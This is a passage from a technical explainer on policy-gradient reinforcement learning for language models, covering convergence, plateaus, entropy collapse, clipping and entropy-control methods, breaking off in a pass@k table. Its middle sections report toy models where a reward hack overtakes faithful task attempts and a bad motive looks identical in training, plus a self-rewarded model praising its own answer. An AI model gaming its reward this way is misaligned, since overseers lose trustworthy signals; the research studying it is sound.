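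The natural gradient avoids these waits when updates are exact. Li and colleagues note that its convergence time does not depend on the number of situations and grows only polynomially with the effective length of the task. They also describe the natural gradient as the basis of PPO and trust region policy optimization.

### How sampling can lock in a worse answer

The natural gradient can lose its advantage when the algorithm estimates the gradient from samples. To keep the average update correct, the algorithm must divide each sampled answer's reward by that answer's probability. In the three-answer example without a baseline, a sample of A raises A's logit by 0.5/0.90 = 0.56 per unit of step size, and a sample of B raises B's by 0.2/0.09 = 2.2. Several samples of B in a row can therefore make B so likely that the policy stops sampling the other answers.

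A second paper, *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021), proved that when all rewards are positive and free of noise, the sampled natural gradient has some chance of converging permanently to any given action, including the worst. The sampled plain gradient converges to the best action in probability, meaning that the chance of the policy's expected reward falling short of the best by any given amount or more shrinks to zero.

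To explain the difference, the paper defines a *committal rate*. Suppose chance makes the algorithm sample the same action at every step. The committal rate measures how quickly the probability of all the other actions then shrinks. Suppose it shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of never trying another action in n steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … = 1/(n + 1)

which goes to zero, so the policy is certain to try something else eventually. If the probability halves each time instead, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the chance of never trying another action stays above 28% for ever. The plain gradient behaves like the first sequence, with a committal rate of 1, while the natural gradient shrinks the other probabilities exponentially.

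Mei and colleagues also proved that this trade-off is general. An algorithm with no outside information about which action is best can be guaranteed to reach it, but then its shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/t. An algorithm that can converge faster has some chance of settling on a worse action. They argue that this explains why the results of PPO and similar methods vary so much with the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. It also explains why running several copies and keeping the best helps. If each run had a 20% chance of failure, five independent runs would all fail only 0.03% of the time.

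The baseline also affects whether a policy gets stuck on a worse action. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, used the natural gradient with a baseline of −1 to train a policy with two actions, whose rewards were 1 and 0. Both advantages were positive, so sampling either action made it more likely. As the step size increased across three settings, the share of runs that settled on the action with a reward of 0 rose from 5% to 14% to 22%.

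Chung and colleagues found that the choice of baseline can change which action a policy settles on, even when the variance is the same. Reducing variance, the usual explanation for baselines, therefore can't be their only effect. The experiment used three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and started the best action at a probability of about 0.6%. It compared two baselines that gave the same variance, one 0.5 above the variance-minimising value and one 0.5 below it. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some with the lower baseline settled on the second-best. Even the variance-minimising baseline sometimes led to the second-best action, because it could fall below 0.7 and make that action's advantage positive. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards raises the best action's probability whichever action the policy samples.

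In practice nobody knows those two rewards in advance, but the policy's expected reward is a good substitute. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proved that with this baseline, the sampled natural gradient converges to the best policy at a rate of 1/t. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, since their variance remains unbounded even with it. The group averages in RLOO and GRPO estimate this same baseline from only a few samples.

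Another solution is to draw the training samples from a different policy that tries every action often enough. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient then reaches the best action with any bounded baseline, provided the updates correct for the changed probabilities. This works for a handful of actions, but no policy can regularly try every possible answer of a language model.

The plain gradient's guarantee is also of limited practical use, because it ensures only that a policy eventually leaves the worse action, and a training run may end long before that. In Chung and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with the plain gradient could stay near the worse action when the baseline was negative.

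### Prompts on which every answer scores alike

Training can raise an answer's probability only if rewards differ. In the simplified policy, the expected logit changes have sizes p(b) × |r(b) − J|, which add up to the average distance between a reward and the mean reward J. That average can't be larger than the standard deviation of the rewards. If nearly every answer earns the same reward, the expected changes are close to zero, whether the answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

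Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved the corresponding result for language models in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the standard deviation of its reward is small, even if the expected reward is far from the best possible. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a mean reward of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.01. In their experiments, prompts with a small reward standard deviation were common and made the reward rise extremely slowly.

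GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't help when every attempt in a group fails. If the model succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, even a group of 64 will include a success only 0.6% of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, a common practice, was the most promising remedy that Razin and colleagues explored. In the two-answer calculation, if demonstrations raise the best answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the later wait under the plain gradient falls from about 10,000 units of time to 108.

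### Shared parameters and plateaus

The calculations so far ignore the fact that a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Progress on one prompt can therefore improve or worsen performance on another. When it worsens performance, it can cause *plateaus*, long periods in which the total reward barely rises.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed the smallest case. Suppose the right answer to one question is yes and the right answer to another is no. The policy has separate parameters for each question and one shared parameter that makes "yes" more likely for both. Let J₁ and J₂ be the success rates on the two questions, and write u₁ for J₁(1 − J₁) and u₂ for J₂(1 − J₂). Under average policy-gradient updates, the success rates change as follows:

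dJ₁/dt = 2u₁² − u₁u₂

dJ₂/dt = 2u₂² − u₁u₂

The first term on each line comes from the question's own rewards, and the second comes from the other question, which pushes the shared parameter the wrong way. If J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0.1, J₁ rises at a rate of 0.1025 while J₂ falls at a rate of 0.0063, so the policy gets worse at the second question as it learns the first. The interference fades once the policy has learned the first question, but by then success on the second may be so rare that learning is slow. At a success rate of 1%, J₂ would rise at a rate of only 0.0002 even without interference.

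Schaul and colleagues showed that long plateaus of this kind occur only with both interference and on-policy sampling. About 20% of the runs they started at low success rates passed through a plateau where the total success rate rose by at most 0.00001 per unit of time. The plateaus disappeared when they gave each question a separate network, sampled answers uniformly at random, or trained on the right answers with supervised learning. In supervised learning, the strength of the update depends on 1 − J instead of J(1 − J), where J is the success rate, so the update is strongest when the policy is doing worst. With eight questions and eight possible answers, the policy went through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the last.

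Sharing can also speed up learning. If the right answer to both questions were yes, the second term would be positive, and J₂ would rise at a rate of 0.0387 instead of falling. Similarly, training a language model on easier problems may raise the probability of good answers to a hard problem it has never solved. The convergence theorems do not cover this case, because they assume separate logits for each situation. The waiting times above may therefore be too long for a model trained on related problems, or too short for one trained on conflicting ones.

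### How the starting policy decides between equal rewards

Many answers can earn the same reward. For example, a program that passes its tests may be tidy or messy, and the model may have reached it by different reasoning. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, used toy models to study which of several equally rewarded answers training favours.

In the first model, two actions share the highest reward and a third earns less. The two best actions have the same advantage, but the plain gradient multiplies it by each action's probability. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities therefore changes at the rate

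(p₁ − p₂) × advantage

If the first action starts out more likely, its lead grows for as long as the third action has any probability. Geodesic calls this "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

The lead grows only moderately in a typical case. Suppose a model fails 90% of the time, succeeds with method X 6% of the time and with method Y 4%, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. X then accounts for 60% of successes. Under the equations for average updates, X's share rises to 82% by the time the model succeeds 90% of the time, and to 92% by the time it succeeds 99% of the time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed but not these shares, because it multiplies all the average logit changes for a prompt by the same number. The exact natural gradient would keep X's share at 60%, because two answers with equal rewards grow at the same rate under the replicator equation.

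Sampling adds chance to this process. When Geodesic started the two best actions with equal probabilities, average updates kept them equal, but individual sampled runs ended with very different mixtures of the two. An action that came up more often in the first few samples became more likely, so it also came up more often in later samples. The final mixtures varied less between runs with larger batches and smaller steps.

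In Geodesic's second model, a policy can attempt a task faithfully or use a hack that earns the reward without doing the task. Faithful attempts succeed 80% of the time, so their average reward is 0.8, while the hack always earns 1. Suppose the policy starts with a 90% probability of choosing an option that earns nothing, 9% of making a faithful attempt and 1% of using the hack. The logit for faithful attempts then rises about seven times as fast as the hack's. Training can therefore teach the policy to do the task faithfully before it teaches the hack, even though the hack has a higher average reward.

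That solution doesn't last under average updates. When the policy almost always attempts the task faithfully, the hack still has an advantage of nearly 0.2, so its probability eventually rises. Reaching 50% takes about 270 units of time if the probability is 1% at that point, and about 25,000 if it is 0.01%. A good starting policy can delay the hack beyond the end of a training run, but the hack's probability will keep rising if training continues with the same reward. With sampled updates, some starting points in Geodesic's simulations that were safe under average updates led to hacking when the policy happened to sample the hack early.

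The third model applies the same mathematics to motives. One motive leads to good behaviour everywhere, while another leads to the same behaviour in training but to failure elsewhere. Both earn the same reward, so the motive that starts out more common becomes even more common relative to the other. Geodesic ran three simulations with different starting mixtures of the two motives. Only the run in which the good motive started out more common generalised well. The success rates during training were indistinguishable, so a developer who watched only the training reward would not have seen the difference.

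Geodesic stresses that these models do not prove that language models behave the same way. They use three options and a single task, and a language model has far more of both. Geodesic also cites a 2026 experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues that found similar dynamics in language models. That experiment used models fine-tuned on a mixture of behaviours, so it does not show how often ordinary training produces these dynamics.

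### Sixty runs of one model

An experiment from October 2026 shows how far runs from one starting model can diverge. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model with 2 billion parameters, on rewards that the model chose itself. The training used GRPO for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts, mostly moral dilemmas and questions about the model itself. After each answer, Zhong asked the model to rate it from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria, and used the rating as the answer's reward. In 30 runs, the request only asked for a grade. In the other 30, it told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. The rating reply was rewarded only for giving a valid number, so the training did not directly reward generous ratings.

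The 60 runs all produced somewhat different models, although they started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some models described human-like feelings, some expressed bliss or love for the universe, and one became a Party loyalist. Another wrote strings of hyphenated words. One praised its own answer as a complete draft worth full marks, which is a simple form of reward hacking. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but the trained models gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to "the Guardian Angel of China".

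The original model always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering. After training, many versions claimed feelings or consciousness, and a few claimed to be suffering. Some versions had learned to answer yes to almost any question, so Zhong also analysed the results without those that did this excessively. The claims are poor evidence about the models' inner states, because training had rewarded whatever answers the model rated highly.

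Within each set of 30 runs, the model, prompts and instructions were the same, so the differences must have come from chance, mainly in which answers the model sampled. The changing reward probably amplified these differences. In Geodesic's models the rewards stay fixed, but here each update could also change how the model rated its next answers. A style that earned high ratings early could become both more common and more highly rated. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately, so the experiment can't show how much of the divergence came from self-rating. Runs with an accurate external check would probably differ less in what the check measures, but they could still differ in other traits.

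The starting model can also make runs converge. *What am I, if not an AI?* used reinforcement learning to discourage two models from identifying themselves as language models, without specifying what they should claim to be instead. In most runs, Mistral 7B adopted the same persona, a Catholic American woman. Llama 3.1 8B's personas varied more, though most were rural, working-class Americans. One possible explanation is that Mistral started with one human persona that was much more likely than the rest, while Llama started with several of similar probability, so chance had more influence on which one became more likely.

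## Why entropy collapses and what slows it

Policy-gradient training usually lowers entropy, because the policy's likely answers tend to be its better ones and the updates make those answers more likely. Some of this drop is learning, since a model that makes fewer mistakes spreads its probability over fewer answers. But if entropy collapses early, the policy keeps sampling nearly identical answers and the updates shrink, even though it may not have found better answers.

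### Measuring entropy during training

A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to calculate the entropy over all of them, so researchers measure it token by token. At each position in a sampled answer, they calculate the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. They then average over all positions and answers in a batch. The average is often low even before training, because the context makes many tokens almost certain. If nine positions in ten allow only one token and the tenth is an even choice between two, the average is 0.69/10, or about 0.07.

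Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked entropy in 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and programming problems without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply at the start, then fell slowly towards zero. On average, 73% of the drop and 76% of the improvement in validation scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, 94% of the drop had occurred, and scores improved very little over the remaining two thirds of the run.

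### The covariance rule

Take a policy with a separate logit for each action, and suppose an update changes the logit of action b by Δz(b). The softmax function then changes the action's probability by about p(b) × (Δz(b) − m), where m is the average logit change weighted by the actions' probabilities. Entropy is −Σ p(b) log p(b), so for small updates it changes by

ΔH ≈ −Σ p(b) × (Δz(b) − m) × log p(b)

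The derivative has another term, the sum of all the probability changes, but it is zero. The sum that remains is a *covariance*, which measures whether two quantities tend to be above their averages together:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

Entropy falls when the logits of likely actions rise more than those of unlikely ones. Under the plain gradient, the expected logit change is the step size times the action's probability times its advantage. The rule then becomes

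ΔH ≈ −step size × Cov(log p, p × advantage)

For the natural gradient, the factor p before the advantage disappears.

In the example with an acceptable answer A, a poor answer B and an excellent answer C, the entropy is 0.358. The table shows the covariance for one average update with the plain gradient.

| Answer | Probability | Log-probability minus its average | Logit change minus its average | Product of the three |
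|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +0.252 | +0.0042 | 0.00095 |
| B | 0.09 | −2.050 | −0.0406 | 0.00750 |
| C | 0.01 | −4.248 | −0.0104 | 0.00044 |

The products add up to 0.0089, so entropy falls by 0.0089 per unit of step size. About 84% of the fall comes from B, the worst answer, becoming rarer.

Entropy can rise again after it first falls. Under average updates, C eventually overtakes A, and when the two are equally likely, entropy is at least 0.69, almost twice its starting value. It then falls again as C becomes nearly certain. If a policy never samples C, its entropy falls without rising again.

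### Likely and rare actions

Individual samples can move entropy in either direction. With the mean reward as the baseline, the effects in the example are as follows.

| Sampled answer | How often | Advantage | Change in entropy per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | +0.022 | −0.0009 |
| B | 9% | −0.278 | −0.1034 |
| C | 1% | +0.522 | +0.1199 |

These changes again average −0.0089 when weighted by how often the policy samples each answer. The direction of each change depends on whether the action is likely or rare and on the sign of its advantage.

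| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely action | Entropy falls as the favourite becomes more certain | Entropy rises as the favourite loses probability to the alternatives |
| Rare action | Entropy rises as an alternative gains on the favourite | Entropy falls as an alternative loses probability, mostly to the favourite |

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved in *STARE* that a single probability threshold, about 0.87 in the example, separates likely from rare actions in this sense. They also proved that the effects cancel on average if every sampled action gets the same advantage. Entropy therefore falls systematically only when advantages are related to probabilities. The two are usually related because a pre-trained model's likely choices are often right. In a GRPO run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout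 training and was larger for easy prompts than for hard ones.

A fall in entropy can also reinforce itself. The policy samples rare tokens less often, so the updates that would raise entropy again become less frequent.

### The entropy–performance law

Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula linked entropy H to the validation score R in their runs:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data but seemingly not on the algorithm, since GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm all produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both constants changed smoothly with model size.

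Under the formula, the score reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy is zero and exp(H) is 1. For example, if a model scores 20% at an entropy of 0.7 and 35% at 0.3, then a is about 22.6 and b about 65.5, so the predicted maximum is about 43%. The researchers used only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models to predict the scores over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

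Entropy and scores both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth formula linking them could fit well even if neither caused the other. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether higher scores depend on losing entropy by using an adjustable entropy bonus to hold a model's entropy near its value before training. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus.

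Cui and colleagues offer the formula only for runs without entropy control, so the result does not contradict it. They also note that other researchers have seen different patterns with other models or with off-policy data. But the result suggests that the ceiling comes from the training recipe and that a different recipe can raise it.

### How well the covariance rule works in practice

The link between logit changes and entropy follows from ordinary calculus, and it holds well in real models. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared successive checkpoints from 11 training runs, calculating the covariance over the whole vocabulary. The covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 13% in the size of the change.

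Predicting the logit changes from the advantages is much harder. Jin and colleagues recorded the covariance between log-probabilities and advantages in five training settings and found that it correlated only weakly with the change in entropy. They suspect the optimizer is responsible. The theory assumes plain gradient ascent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter according to its past gradients.

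Another problem is that the practical estimate of the covariance compares each token's log-probability with the average for the whole batch, although a probability of 0.3 may be high at one position and low at another. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives an estimate that uses the entropy at the token's own position. Across three models, its rank correlation with the measured entropy change was 0.61 to 0.72, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the batch-wide covariance. Both estimates ignore AdamW's rescaling, so the optimizer is probably not the main reason for the batch-wide covariance's weak correlations.

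### What speeds up the fall

To find out what drives the collapse, Jin and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 problems. One cause was reusing each batch of rollouts for several updates. The trained model's entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two, and 0.018 with four. The extra updates raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by less than one percentage point.

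Less varied training data also lowered entropy. In all but one comparison between subsets of equal size, those chosen by a clustering method meant to reduce diversity led to lower entropy than those chosen at random. Low diversity did not necessarily harm performance, though, since a clustered subset of 616 problems gave results comparable to the full set.

The sign of the advantages affected entropy the most. Entropy fell to 0.015 when training used only tokens with positive or zero advantages, but ended at 0.884 when it used only tokens with negative or zero advantages. Jin and colleagues explain that likely tokens dominate the samples, so positive updates mostly raise the probability of tokens that were already likely, and negative updates mostly lower it.

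For any one prompt, rewarding only the correct answers and penalizing only the wrong ones push the policy in the same average direction on fresh samples, because the two differ only by a baseline and a scale factor. The average update therefore cannot explain this contrast. It probably comes from reusing each batch, since these runs made four updates per batch. Repeated positive updates raise the probability of the particular answers in the batch, while repeated negative updates shift probability from those answers to ones that were not sampled.

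### PPO's clipping and its asymmetry

PPO and GRPO clip the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Every ratio is 1 at the first update on a new batch, so clipping has an effect only when the algorithm reuses the batch.

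Because the 20% clipping limit is relative to a token's current probability, it restricts increases for rare tokens more than for likely ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before clipping removes the gradient that raises it. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach the limit only at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never restricts its increase. Even if the rare token gained the full 20% from every batch, it would need about 22 batches to reach a probability of 0.5.

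The upper limit therefore mainly blocks updates on rare tokens with positive advantages, which would raise entropy. The lower limit mainly blocks updates on rare tokens with negative advantages, which would lower entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that entropy rose in experiments without the upper limit and fell in those without the lower one. Similarly, when Jin and colleagues loosened only the lower limit from 20% to 28%, final entropy fell from 0.018 to 0.016. When they tightened it to 12%, final entropy rose to 0.047.

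Clipping slows the fall in entropy somewhat. Petrenko and colleagues proved that if all probabilities stay within the 20% limits, one batch cannot reduce entropy by more than 20%. This guarantee is weak because ten such reductions in a row would leave only 11% of the original entropy.

### Rounding errors that tighten the upper limit

Petrenko and colleagues also found that some collapses come from how computers store numbers. Language-model training commonly uses BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values but keeps few digits. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a log-probability of about −4.61, where neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.03 apart. Rounding the old and new log-probabilities can therefore change the ratio of the new probability to the old by up to about 3%.

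The errors make the calculated ratio too high on average, because calculating it means taking an exponential, which magnifies upward errors more than downward ones. Tokens with positive advantages therefore reach the upper limit too early and tokens with negative advantages reach the lower limit too late, and both effects reduce entropy.

The researchers solved this by keeping full precision when calculating the ratio. They also switched training to FP16, another 16-bit format, which stores more digits over a smaller range. They tested the changes on Qwen3-8B with AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks in simulated apps. Entropy had collapsed under DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards groups with equal rewards, but it rose after the changes. Some collapses in earlier studies may therefore have been numerical artefacts.

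### Entropy bonuses

The traditional remedy is to add the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the quantity that training maximizes. This shifts probability from likely tokens to rare ones, whether or not the rare tokens are useful.

The right coefficient for an entropy bonus is hard to find. Cui and colleagues found that values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while at 0.01 entropy exploded. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not give better accuracy than the other methods. A KL penalty towards the reference model also stabilized entropy, but accuracy fell.

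An adjustable coefficient avoids some of this trouble. Jin and colleagues tested a version from earlier work that applies the bonus only when entropy is below a target and keeps strengthening it until entropy reaches the target. The score still depends on the target chosen. A target of 0.366, the model's entropy before training, gave an average mathematics score of 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for GRPO without a bonus. A target of 0.2 gave 43.1%.

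Entropy bonuses also take up memory. Calculating the exact entropy requires the logits of every token in the vocabulary at every position, whereas the ordinary update can use memory-saving methods that never store them all.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead adds an entropy term to each token's advantage. This favours tokens at positions where the model is uncertain, which are often turning points in its reasoning. But it does not reliably preserve entropy. Hao and colleagues showed that updates at uncertain positions tend to change entropy the most, whether they raise or lower it. Giving these updates more weight can therefore speed up a fall in entropy that has already begun, as it did in their experiments and in those of Jin and colleagues.

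### DAPO's higher upper limit

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% and leaves the lower limit at 20%. A token's probability can then rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one batch, instead of to 0.012, and it could reach one half in about 16 batches instead of 22. The change requires no extra computation.

According to the online survey *Entropy Control in LLM-RL*, DAPO brought Qwen2.5-32B to 50 points on AIME 2024, three more than DeepSeek had reached with the same model, and took half as many training steps. DAPO made three changes besides raising the upper clipping limit, so the higher limit may explain only part of the gain. When Cui and colleagues added only the higher limit to GRPO, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 38.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 47.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

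The method's main drawback is that nothing holds entropy at a chosen level. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, entropy rose to 0.539, well above its value before training, and the average score was about one point lower than with ordinary GRPO. Petrenko and colleagues also saw entropy grow out of control in some DAPO runs. The method also can't help when training is fully on-policy, because clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch.

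### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

A small number of tokens account for much of the fall in entropy. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the average token contributed 0.003 to the batch-wide covariance, while the top 0.02% contributed 5.65 on average. They designed two methods that act only on these high-covariance tokens.

Both methods score each token by subtracting the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiplying the two differences. The score is high for likely tokens with positive advantages and for rare tokens with negative ones. *Clip-Cov* randomly selects high-scoring tokens, 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update. *KL-Cov* keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but adds a penalty on them for moving away from the policy that generated the rollouts. The penalty applies to 0.2% of the batch for the 7-billion-parameter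 model and 0.02% for the larger one.

The table shows the average scores on the seven benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with 28% upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Once GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov each need only a few extra lines of code, but they add settings that developers have to tune.

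Other researchers saw smaller gains or none. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Clip-Cov scored within 0.1 points of GRPO, and KL-Cov scored 1.5 points lower. They also tried leaving out the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov but choosing them at random from those with positive advantages. The average score was again almost the same, but entropy ended at 0.058, compared with 0.209 for Clip-Cov. Selecting tokens by covariance therefore helped preserve entropy in this setting but did little for accuracy.

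Clip-Cov does not prevent every kind of collapse. In one run by Yu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on math problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and it almost never gave final results in the required format. Nearly every attempt failed, so most updates contained no useful signal, and Clip-Cov had almost nothing to act on. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes another run in which Clip-Cov helped early on but did not prevent a later collapse in answer length.

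### REPO and ADAPO

REPO, a family of methods by Petrenko and colleagues, changes the advantage of each token:

new advantage = advantage − β × (log-probability − average log-probability)

The average is over the policy's own choices at that position. A positive β raises the advantage of unlikely tokens and lowers that of likely ones. In the three-answer example with β = 0.05, A's advantage drops from 0.022 to 0.009 and C's rises from 0.522 to 0.734. The poor answer, B, also rises, from −0.278 to −0.176, so training pushes it down less.

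On average, this is equivalent to an entropy bonus, but it needs only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, so it takes no extra memory. After each round of rollouts, a simple controller doubles the strength if entropy is below its initial value and halves it if entropy is above. If entropy stays too high, the controller reverses the sign to push entropy down.

REPO-R, the version used in the main experiments, also scales the correction by the size of the advantage, so tokens with zero advantage are unaffected. The correction strengthens the reward for rare successes and weakens the penalty for rare failures.

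ADAPO instead controls entropy through the clipping limits. It starts with DAPO's upper limit of 28% and then varies that limit between 20% and 32%, raising it when entropy is below its initial value and lowering it when entropy is above. Unlike DAPO, it can therefore correct a rise in entropy as well as a fall.

REPO-R and ADAPO scored higher than GRPO and DAPO, the methods they build on, and kept entropy steady. Their models were also better at learning a second task. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either competition mathematics or AppWorld, then switched to the other. Models trained with GRPO, which had lost almost 90% of their entropy in the first stage, did poorly in the second. Models trained with DAPO, and especially REPO, kept exploring and improving.

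The best AppWorld results came from plain RLOO, with FP16 and only one update per batch. With this setup, Qwen3-32B completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. This suggests that much of the benefit of entropy control comes from repairing damage caused by reusing rollouts and by rounding. Staying fully on-policy is slower, because rollout generation and training have to wait for each other.

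### Reweighting tokens

STEER, the method that Hao and colleagues propose, uses their estimate of how much each token's update will change entropy. It multiplies the token's contribution by

exp(−α × estimated change ÷ largest estimated change in the batch)

STEER uses the absolute values of both changes, so it restrains rises in entropy as well as falls. If α is 0.1, the token with the largest estimated change keeps 90% of its weight, and tokens with little effect on entropy keep almost all of theirs. Training therefore continues almost normally on most tokens. Estimating the changes requires the entropy at every position, which is calculated from the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

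Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.6% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with STEER, compared with 44.2% with GRPO and 45.7% with Clip-Cov. These figures are averages of two training runs. STEER's gains over GRPO were smaller on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, at 0.5 to 2.5 points across three model sizes. STEER also remained stable when the researchers removed almost all clipping, scoring 48.5% against GRPO's 44.9%.

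STARE gives extra weight to rare tokens with positive advantages, whose updates raise entropy. It ranks the tokens by probability within the batch and selects a fixed percentage from the bottom, which takes less compute than calculating the exact threshold at each position. One variant also reduces the weight of rare tokens with negative advantages. The reweighting applies only when entropy is below a target; otherwise the method is ordinary GRPO.

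The extra weight needed depends on how strongly each token's probability is related to the reward. In the three-answer example, C's updates would need about 8.4 times their usual weight to stop entropy from falling. In a long answer, each token is only weakly related to the final reward, so the effects of different tokens almost cancel. Luo and colleagues show that, under certain statistical assumptions, the extra weight required shrinks in proportion to the length of the answer. For long answers, a slight change in weights can therefore make entropy rise instead of fall.

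STARE was tested on models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, it outperformed DAPO and other methods by 4% to 8% in average accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter models trained for more than 5,000 steps with entropy near its target. Developers have to choose that target, the share of tokens to reweight, and the size of the weights.

### Does higher entropy itself help?

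Entropy can fall because a model loses wrong answers, right answers or both. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. Its correct answers take four equally likely forms, and its wrong answers take 16. The entropy over whole answers is ln 2 + 0.5 ln 4 + 0.5 ln 16, or about 2.77. If the model learns to solve the problem every time and still uses all four correct forms equally, the entropy halves to ln 4, or about 1.39.

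Yu and colleagues found that the average entropy per token was higher in failed answers than in successful ones in all 12 models they studied. The difference remained clear in 10 of the 12 when they compared answers to the same questions. A method that keeps entropy high may therefore be preserving mistakes.

Jin and colleagues tested many methods on one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks. All the methods except the first made four updates per batch.

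| Training method | Entropy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| 28% upper limit | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Entropy bonus with target of 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% |
| Adjustable weight on positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7% |
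| Negative or zero advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7% |
| Positive or zero advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% |

The two highest scores are almost equal, although one model had 11 times as much entropy as the other. The best method, which is the researchers' own, adjusts the weight of positive advantages to keep entropy near 0.2. But it beat GRPO with four updates by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

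Yu and colleagues likewise found no consistent relationship between entropy and accuracy across six training methods. One method drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71.0% of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 71.8% after GRPO. They ran each method only once per model size, so small differences between methods mean little. *What Broke & Why* also describes runs in which low entropy accompanied useful learning, and others in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated without a trend.

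There is better evidence that entropy matters while a model is still learning. Petrenko and colleagues found that total entropy over a run predicted final accuracy better than entropy at the end did. Runs that differed in entropy only in their last steps performed about equally well. The relationship was stronger on AppWorld, where the agent has to discover new ways of completing tasks, than on competition mathematics, on which they suspect the Qwen3 models had already been trained extensively. The methods compared also differed in other ways, so entropy may not be the whole cause. But the pattern is consistent with variety helping a policy find better answers and mattering little once it has found them.

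## What narrowing does to the range of answers

A narrowed policy gives fewer different answers to the same prompt. This improves its accuracy if the answers it keeps are right, but it may lose solutions that the original model found only occasionally. On questions with no single right answer, it may also leave out views that many people hold.

### Pass@k

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

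pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The pass@k of a benchmark is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a base model, one that has had only pre-training, solves each problem in a benchmark with probability 0.05. After training with rewards, it solves 60% of the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 54.0% |
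| 10 | 40.1% | 60.0% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 60.0% |

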